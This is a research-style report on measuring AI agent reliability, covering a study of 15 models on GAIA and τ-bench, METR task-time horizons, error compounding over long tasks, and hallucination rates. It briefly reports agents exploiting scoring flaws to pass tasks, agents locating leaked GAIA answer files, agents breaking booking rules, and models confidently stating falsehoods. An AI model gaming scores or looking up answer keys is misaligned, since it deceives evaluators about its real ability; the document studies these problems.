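Rabanser and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reliability lags behind capability, using 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They conclude that accuracy rose quickly over that period while reliability improved only slightly, though their figures are more mixed. Agents now break rules far less often, and an agent that succeeds at a task once is more likely than before to succeed at it again. But agents have made little consistent progress at telling which of their own results are wrong.

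### What the study measured

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Rabanser and colleagues tested each on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. People typically answer more than 90% correctly. The other benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and pays refunds for simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, including answer keys that required an agent to cancel flights against the airline's rules. Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

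The researchers ran each task five times and then repeated the tests under three kinds of disturbance. In the first, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each request in five casual versions with typos and abbreviations. In the second, each tool call had a 20% chance of failing. The third changed the format of the data, for example by renaming a field or turning "14:00" into "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

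The study sorts the results into four dimensions:

- Consistency is how far repeated runs agree. Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if they split evenly. The dimension also covers whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order and uses similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness is accuracy under a disturbance divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
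- Predictability is how well the agent's confidence matches its results. If c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². This is a version of the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and discrimination.
- Safety is 1 minus the share of tasks with a broken rule multiplied by the average severity of those violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

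The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores online.

### Rules, confidence and rephrased requests

The clearest improvement is in following rules. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, broke at least one rule on 64% of its τ-bench runs, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, did so on 5%, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. That is more than a tenfold cut, or one nine, in 21 months. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, was no better at 6%, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Across the study, the most common violations are wrong charges and refunds.

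The remaining violations are not clearly milder. Average severity was 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.6 for GPT-5.5, both above medium, but GPT-5.5 broke rules in so few runs that its average means little. The overall reliability score leaves out safety, so it doesn't reflect the large fall in violations.

Calibration also improved, but some of the improvement follows automatically from higher accuracy. An agent that always claims 88% confidence becomes better calibrated as its success rate rises towards 88%, even if it has learned nothing about its own limits. This seems to be what happened on τ-bench, where Rabanser and colleagues found every agent severely overconfident. If an agent is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, average confidence was about 88% for both Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2 and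 90% for GPT-5.5, while accuracy rose from 21% to 60% and then 79%.

Results on GAIA are better evidence that agents have learned to report how likely they are to be right. GPT-5.2 answered 33% of the questions correctly, and its calibration score implies that its average confidence was at most 52%. Claude Opus 4.7 consistently understated its chances of being right.

Discrimination, which matters more to someone deciding what to check, has a worse record. An agent that assigned confidence at random would score 0.5. On τ-bench, the score rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, but on GAIA it fell from 0.80 to 0.76 between the same two models. The most accurate agent on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA answers 79% of questions correctly but scores 0.57 for discrimination, well below Claude 3 Haiku's 0.73. A firm that used this agent's confidence to choose which answers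 to review would do only slightly better than if it picked them at random.

This supports the sceptics' claim that people have to check everything because nobody can predict where the errors are. However, the study tested only the self-assessments that agents give when prompted. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because it is the only one available to most customers, who can't see the probabilities inside a commercial model. They mention alternatives, such as having a second model judge the whole run, but didn't test whether these would find more errors.

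Most agents were already robust to failed tool calls and changed data formats, but less so to rephrased requests. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its normal accuracy when GPT-4o reworded the questions, which would take it from about 69% correct to 53%. The newer OpenAI model did better here too, with GPT-5.5 keeping 91% of its accuracy on GAIA compared with 73% for GPT-5.2.

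Rewording requests hurt agents' performance less on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has only a few possible actions, so it often takes the right one even if it slightly misreads the request. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead to a different web search and misdirect every later step.

However, GPT-4o's rewordings were not always equivalent to the original questions. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A casual version names both France and Paris, which gives away the first step. If other rewordings made questions harder or dropped a detail, they caused some of the lost accuracy.

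### When an agent fails every time

The finding that outcome consistency barely improved needs careful interpretation, because the formula gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. Claude 3 Haiku answers only 13% of GAIA questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency is 0.84, the same as that of the most accurate agent, which answers 79% correctly.

On Princeton University's tracker, Claude 3 Haiku averages 16.7% accuracy and 0.80 outcome consistency across both benchmarks. An agent with 50% accuracy has a consistency of 0.55, and the four agents with accuracies between 74% and 80% have consistencies between 0.81 and 0.87. An agent that goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding will therefore tend to become less consistent before it becomes more so. The consistency trend across a group of improving agents can be flat even if they dependably succeed at many more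 tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary because they have more ways to solve a problem. Small models' higher failure rate may also explain part of this result, because repeated failure counts as consistency.

There are good reasons to give credit for consistent failure, since agent B, whose failures repeat, is easier to manage than agent A. But most customers also want to know whether an agent that did a job correctly yesterday will do it correctly today. The published scores contain enough information to estimate this. If a is accuracy, C is outcome consistency and each task has K runs, then the average of p² over the tasks is

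m = (C + 4a − 1) / 4

and the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is

pass^2 = (K × m − a) / (K − 1)

Dividing pass^2 by a gives the chance that an agent succeeds again after succeeding once. The results for the three agents are:

| Benchmark | Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of succeeding again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | 13% | 0.84 | 61% |
| GAIA | GPT-5.2 | 33% | 0.58 | 60% |
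| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.60 | 80% |
| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | 21% | 0.76 | 56% |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | 60% | 0.80 | 87% |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.5 | 79% | 0.83 | 92% |

The τ-bench rows use K = 3 runs per task, although the paper describes five. The accuracies on the tracker's τ-bench pages for these agents are multiples of 1/78, which is consistent with three runs on each of 26 tasks.

Agents have become much more dependable, as measured by how often they fail a task when they retry it after succeeding. On GAIA, this rate fell from 40% for GPT-5.2 to 20% for GPT-5.5, although outcome consistency hardly changed. The overall failure rate fell by a similar proportion, from 67% to 37%. The most accurate agent on GAIA fails about 6% of retries after a success.

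The measure can't show that dependability improves independently of accuracy, since it tends to rise whenever accuracy does. Agent A would score 90% on it just because each of its runs has a 90% chance of success. The best results here are also far below the 99.9% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan want from an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting. GPT-5.5 would fail about one in twelve of the airline tasks it had just completed if it tried them again.

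Progress since the first τ-bench results has nevertheless been large. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and succeeded on all eight runs for fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three runs for 18 or 19 of the 26 airline tasks. Its test was easier, because it needed three successes instead of eight and the faulty answer keys had been removed, but those differences are unlikely to account for all of the gain.

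### Whether the overall gain is small

Overall reliability on the tracker ranges from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.87 for the best agent, while accuracy rises from 17% to 75% between the same two agents. Reliability had less room to rise because it started much closer to its maximum. It still lags accuracy when each gain is measured against the room left for improvement, but by much less. The distance from a perfect reliability score fell by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the failure rate fell by 70%, from 83% to 25%.

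How far reliability lags behind capability depends on the benchmark. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the distance from perfect reliability on τ-bench fell by 42%, nearly as much as the failure rate, which fell by 48%. On GAIA, the distance fell by 25% and the failure rate by 44%. Rabanser and colleagues also found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. They suggest that agents can behave consistently more easily when they have a fixed set of tools and rules.

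According to the tracker's commentary, GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor, although GPT-5.5 scores 0.79 and GPT-5.2 scores 0.72. That comparison may be with GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning, which the study counts as a separate model.

In *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, the software company causaLens reports that accuracy on GAIA rose by 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, which it calls a sevenfold gap. These figures come from an earlier draft of the paper. Reliability also had less room to improve, since Claude 3 Haiku's GAIA scores were 0.87 below the maximum for accuracy but only 0.31 below it for reliability. Relative to that room, accuracy rose about two and a half times as fast as reliability.

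The overall score is an average of three different measures, not a success rate, so halving its distance from a perfect 1 doesn't halve the number of accidents. About three quarters of the difference between Claude 3 Haiku and the best agent comes from predictability. Robustness makes up a third of the score but contributes almost nothing to the difference, because Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.92 on it and had almost no room to improve.

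Predictability depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that reports complete certainty every time gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but across the 15 agents the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. On GAIA alone it is about 0.76. More accurate agents are more reliable by the study's own score, but some of that relationship comes from how the score is built.

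A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research papers, strongly recommended the study but warned that the overall score counts the same property more than once if the twelve underlying metrics are correlated. The reviewer also objected to the equal weights, since a bank would care much more about a broken rule than about an agent whose completion times vary.

How much weight to give the way an agent does a task is especially open to judgment. Two thirds of the consistency score concerns the agent's actions and use of resources, and only one third concerns whether it succeeds. Agents usually choose similar kinds of action on each run but perform them in a different order. An auditor might object to this, but a customer who gets the right refund probably won't notice. Variable costs are a more practical problem because they make it hard for a firm to budget. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's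 use of resources typically varied from run to run by about half of its average.

### Corrections and weak points in the tests

The first version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were. Its formula mistakenly gave zero to any task on which the runs didn't all agree, so four successes out of five scored the same as an even split. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench still shows an older table, in which outcome consistency ranges from 0.31 to 0.77. Those figures are the share of tasks on which every run agreed, from 8 to 20 of the 26. Four readers independently noticed the error, and the final version uses (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded.

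When there are few runs, the new formula instead gives scores that are slightly too high. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score zero, but with five runs per task it will score 0.2 on average, because chance alone makes some sets of runs lopsided. This affects all agents and shrinks the differences between their scores.

The team also found that agents could find GAIA's answers. Each question's correct answer was in a file in a folder the agent could open, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents often went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. Rabanser and colleagues closed all three leaks for the final version. They also fixed faults that had hindered agents, including one that made every task with an Excel file fail. The leaks could have inflated both accuracy and consistency in the earlier results, since an agent that looks up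 the answer will probably get it right every time.

The near-perfect scores for coping with failed tool calls are partly due to an easy test. The software triggers a fault on 20% of calls, but it then automatically retries each failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Under the procedure in the paper's appendix, only about 10% of the faults remain after all three retries, so the agent sees a failure on roughly 2% of its calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use, where a company may reorganise a whole database or replace the interface to a tool.

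Each benchmark used only one harness, and a different one could change the results considerably. There is an example on *HAL*, a leaderboard from the same Princeton University team, involving CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a harness built on Anthropic's Claude Code than with the team's own, especially after the team corrected some marking errors by hand and declared the benchmark solved. A better harness might improve consistency as well as accuracy, for instance by making an agent check its work before it finishes. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Until they do, their results apply to models in fairly generic harnesses and may not apply to the products that companies sell.

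### Why the same prompt gives different results

Some variation between runs is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable next piece of text. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable one, so identical prompts should produce identical replies. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but the agents still varied from run to run.

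The main reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the last digit. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A language model does billions of such additions for each piece of text. The provider's servers process requests from many customers together, and the number of requests in a batch can change how the chips divide the sums. A customer's reply can therefore depend on how busy the servers are.

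These differences are usually too small to matter. But occasionally two possible next words have almost the same probability, and a change in the last digit reverses their order. For an agent, one different word in a search query can bring up different web pages, and the two runs may have little in common after that. Agents' runs also vary because websites change and because the simulated customer in τ-bench is itself a language model.

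The study couldn't set the temperature to zero for reasoning models, because their providers don't let customers change it. Those models ran at their default settings, which may have made them less consistent. Most of the newest models in the study are reasoning models and most of the older ones aren't, so the difference in settings may hide some of the improvement in consistency over time. Rabanser and colleagues also point out a bias in the other direction, since some agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy and would then be less consistent in practice than in the study.

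A provider could remove the rounding differences by always doing the arithmetic in the same order, though this usually makes the model slower. That would help engineers reproduce a bug, but it would not make the agent right more often. Suppose a provider did this for agent A, which succeeds on 90% of attempts at any insurance claim. Each exact prompt would always succeed or always fail, and A's outcome consistency would rise to 1. But the next customer's claim would have a different name and slightly different wording, and A might succeed or fail on it for no reason that staff could see, so they would have to check as many claims as before.

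Results on rephrased requests may be a better measure of dependability than results on identical ones, because customers often ask for the same thing but rarely in the same words.

Some failures, however, seem to persist when a task is retried or given to a different model. Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, describes tests on routine office tasks in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. Retrying a failed task tended to give the same wrong answer, models from rival developers failed the same tasks in the same ways, and upgrading to a newer version didn't help. Toloka attributes this to agents misunderstanding what counts as correct under a particular company's policy.

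Toloka has a commercial interest in finding problems that its products could fix, so its account needs independent confirmation. If the account is right, these failures resemble agent B's more than agent A's. Running an agent several times and taking a vote would not correct them, and neither would having a model from another developer review the work.

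## How errors add up over long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake anywhere ruins the result. If mistakes are also independent of each other, the agent completes the task with probability

pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes ten steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, it would have to get 99.99% of its steps right. This calculation is why sceptics expect agents that look good on short tests to fail at long chains of work, such as research.

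LeCun's version concerns auto-regressive language models, which write one token (a short piece of text) at a time. A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the posts in which he set it out. If e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He accepted that training can make e smaller, but thought that only a model that doesn't write token by token could remove the problem. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still making the argument in September 2025.

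Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is correct, but real systems may not meet its assumptions. The algebra assumes that errors are permanent. A commenter under *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* replied that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice, and correct it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and it completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%.

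The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. If errors cluster in certain tasks, long tasks go better than the formula predicts. An agent that gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half also averages 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks. But if one mistake makes the next more likely, long tasks go worse.

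Even for an agent that fits both assumptions, the formula sets no specific limit on length without a value for e. Halving e lets the agent write twice as much with the same chance of success. LeCun's argument therefore rules out correct answers of unlimited length, but not task lengths that double every few months.

### What small gains per step are worth

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions as LeCun and reach a much more optimistic conclusion. The number of steps that an agent can complete with probability s is

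ln(s) / ln(p)

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, a system that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

This also means progress can look slow on short tests while task lengths grow exponentially. An agent that doubles its horizon from 69 steps, then doubles it again, only raises its per-step success rate from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%.

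Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

In one test, seven open models of different sizes answered each turn without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

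Accuracy could have fallen because the transcript grew longer or because it contained mistakes. The researchers separated the two causes by rewriting the models' past answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn one, so length explained part of the drop. But accuracy fell further as they added more errors. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, handled 100 turns of correct history almost perfectly, but mistakes in the history still made them less accurate.

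Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Developers first train language models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a likely continuation of a transcript full of mistakes is another mistake. For such models, pⁿ is too high an estimate because p falls after each error.

Earlier wrong answers had little effect on reasoning models. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were about as accurate on turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than a plausible continuation. It may also have helped that the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each turn afresh. Deleting old turns helped ordinary models too, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully remove the effect of earlier errors.

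Most leading agents now use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may compound errors less than it did. It probably hasn't disappeared, because Sinha and colleagues also found it in agents on more realistic tests, including GAIA.

The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, and DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning reached no more than six. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps, or 99.99% accuracy per step. All of these models are now more than a year old. But adding small numbers is much easier than most steps of real work, where an agent has to choose among many possible actions. The test also gives no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake, which real work might allow.

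### Ord's half-life

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so Ord's model assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time. In his 2025 essay, he compared the 50% horizon to a radioactive half-life, because the agent's success rate halves each time the task grows by that length. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon.

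Ord had only one good comparison at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough, given the noise, to the 0.32 that a constant failure rate predicts. Human results fitted this model less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate implies about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may be better than agents at repairing their mistakes. Alternatively, the average may mix strong and weak engineers, with most of the successes on long tasks coming from the strong ones.

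### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

METR doesn't assume a constant failure rate. It runs each agent several times on about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. It then fits an S-shaped curve, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, T50 is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is T50 × (1/4)^(1/β), so the two horizons are further apart when β is smaller.

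*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on the method, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR switched to a larger set of tasks with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The table gives METR's figures for recent models. Three of these figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied them from METR's data file in October 2026.

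| Model | Task set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | New | 4.9 h | 49 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | New | 5.9 h | 66 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | 12.0 h | 70 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | New | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

All of the ratios are well below Ord's 0.32, and they are very noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled after METR changed the tasks and corrected an error in how it fitted the curve.

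Some of the gap between the two horizons comes from METR's method. Its curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail at them. To fit those failures, the curve has to become shallower everywhere, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR checked this by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model now had more successes, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

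Errors in the human times usually distort the results in the same direction. METR thinks most of its timings are within a factor of three of the true length. When it adjusted Opus 4.6's results for this noise, using four different curves, the ratio between the two horizons came out between 0.17 and 0.20. METR warns against relying on the exact numbers, but they are close to the ratios for GPT-5.2 and Mythos. This suggests that a ratio of about a fifth is probably real and that Opus 4.6's unadjusted ratio of 0.10 was probably a fluke.

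The fluke confused a commenter under the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, who wondered why the 50% and 80% horizons had stopped moving together. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. With Mythos, the 80% horizon caught up, reaching 2.7 times the length of Opus 4.6's.

METR's data is now weakest at the longest horizons. None of its tasks took people longer than 30 hours, so once an agent solves most of the long ones, few tasks remain to show where its success rate drops. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's David Rein wrote that people should take such warnings about noise at face value. Even for Opus 4.6, the uncertainty ran from about five hours to more than 60, and leaving out the few public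 tasks cut the model's 50% horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours. The 80% horizon is now the better guide to progress at the frontier, because it falls at lengths where METR has more tasks. It also partly answers Marcus's complaint about the 50% bar.

Cheating makes measurement even harder, because an agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff review suspicious runs and change the scores. METR didn't consider its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because they depended on how METR scored the runs in which the agent cheated.

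*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's chart on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. The longer tasks address the problem at the top of the range, but settling what happens at 99% reliability requires many more short tasks.

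### Uneven difficulty

A ratio below 0.32 could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out:

success rate = exp(−(t / s)^k)

The parameter s sets the typical length at which failures occur. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant rate.

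But the same ratio can appear when the failure rate is constant on every task. Suppose that, at each task length, an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on the easy half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the hard half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about two hours and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The agent already fails 94% of the hard tasks at two hours, so making the tasks longer adds few new failures. Its failure rate seems to fall with length only because most of the failures on hard tasks happen early.

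*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem is general. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon on METR's curve, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce that curve exactly, and so can a mixture in which the agent becomes more likely to fail as it works through a task. All the ratios in the table are below a quarter, so we can't tell from METR's curves whether errors compound within a task.

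METR's tasks vary in difficulty for agents. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observed that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Agents on these tasks are therefore more like agent B, whose failures repeat, than the 50% figure suggests.

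Repeated runs can also help separate the explanations. If an agent fails at a constant rate, it is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task of the same difficulty. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so requiring two successes should halve the horizon. If agents became less likely to fail as they went on, the horizon would shrink by more than half.

In METR's data, the horizon usually shrinks by less. Zhao's median estimate for leading agents on the newer tasks implies that requiring two successes divides the horizon by only about 1.4. This could be because agents' errors compound, or because tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The result is fragile, because on the newer tasks it is no longer statistically clear if Zhao includes only those that METR timed people doing. It also depends on the assumption that the mix of easy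 and hard tasks is the same at every length. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao checked the proofs and results. One can conclude only that METR's data give no good evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

Experiments that lengthen the same task, such as Sinha and colleagues' running totals, are a better test of whether errors compound. In these experiments, errors compound in ordinary language models and much less in reasoning models, but the tasks so far have mainly been very simple.

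Uneven difficulty also makes it useful to know which tasks are easy. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent's 99% horizon is 51 seconds over all tasks but 17 minutes on the easy tasks alone. A firm that can recognise the easy tasks in advance can therefore safely delegate work 20 times as long as a firm that can't.

### How far behind the 99% horizon is

If all horizons double at the same pace, the delay between the 50% horizon reaching some length and a stricter horizon reaching it is

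doubling time × log₂(T50 / Tp)

where Tp is the stricter horizon. At a ratio of a fifth and a doubling time of four months, the 80% horizon should trail by about nine months.

METR's records allow a rough check on the delay between one model reaching a given task length at 50% reliability and a later model reaching it at 80%. METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its chart in April 2025 with a 50% horizon of about an hour, and ten months later it added GPT-5.2 with an 80% horizon of about an hour. It added GPT-5 in August 2025 with a 50% horizon that it now puts at about three hours, and nine months later it added Mythos with an 80% horizon of about three hours. Two pairs of models are not much evidence, but they give no sign that the delay is growing.

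Other evidence points to a constant delay up to 80%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months, about the same pace that Anthropic gives for the 50% horizon. METR also found that its curves best predicted results on unseen tasks when it gave every model the same slope, which implies a fixed ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. The true slopes could still differ, since estimates of separate slopes may be too noisy to improve the predictions.

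Beyond 80%, everything depends on the shape of the curve. For a doubling time of four months, the possibilities include:

| Curve | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Delay | 99.9% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1/69 | 24 months | 1/693 | 38 months |
| METR's curve, with a ratio of 0.19 | 1/230 | 31 months | 1/3,600 | 47 months |
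| Weibull curve, with k = 0.6 | 1/1,200 | 41 months | 1/54,000 | 63 months |

The delays under Ord's original model, about two years for a 99% success rate and three for 99.9%, are therefore at the optimistic end. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of 14 minutes if the failure rate is constant, four minutes on METR's curve, and 50 seconds on the Weibull curve.

The data can't establish whether the Weibull curve or METR's curve is right. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven models, because the two are almost identical at middling success rates and diverge only at the extremes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. An evaluator needs about 300 independent attempts without a failure to be 95% confident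 that an agent fails less than 1% of the time on some kind of task.

METR nevertheless expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. Hamilton's results partly support this, since k showed no clear tendency to change as models improved. If the shape of the curve stays the same, even the pessimistic delay would remain at 41 months, and agents would still reach 99% reliability on tasks of any given length.

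A constant delay is less plausible at 99.9%, because agents sometimes fail at trivial tasks. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5% even for the shortest tasks, based partly on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. An agent with that cap would have no 99.9% horizon until its developers removed most of those failures, and a longer 50% horizon doesn't show that they are doing so.

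The delay may also vary with the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. An agent that became 99% reliable on two-minute tasks might therefore need little further improvement to be as reliable on 30-minute tasks. Going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks would take much longer.

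All of these delay estimates depend on horizons continuing to double every four months. Growth may be slower outside METR's tests. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal work grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

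## How often models state falsehoods, from the 2025 reasoning models to late 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Both stated more falsehoods than their predecessor, o1, on two tests of factual knowledge. OpenAI (2025) reported this in the models' system card, a document on safety testing that it publishes alongside a new model. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions on many subjects, and PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people.

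| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

The first two columns of figures come from OpenAI. The other two are calculated from them, assuming that OpenAI's "hallucination rate" means the share of wrong answers. The totals are consistent with that assumption.

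OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it makes more accurate claims and more false ones. The PersonQA results fit this. o3 was much less selective about when to answer, answering 92% of the questions compared with o1's 63%. Of the additional 29 percentage points, 12 were correct answers and 17 were wrong, so o3's additional answers were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 75% for the answers o1 gave.

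o4-mini had a different problem. OpenAI expected it to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. On PersonQA it was slightly less likely than o3 to give a false answer when it didn't have the right one, but it lacked the right one far more often.

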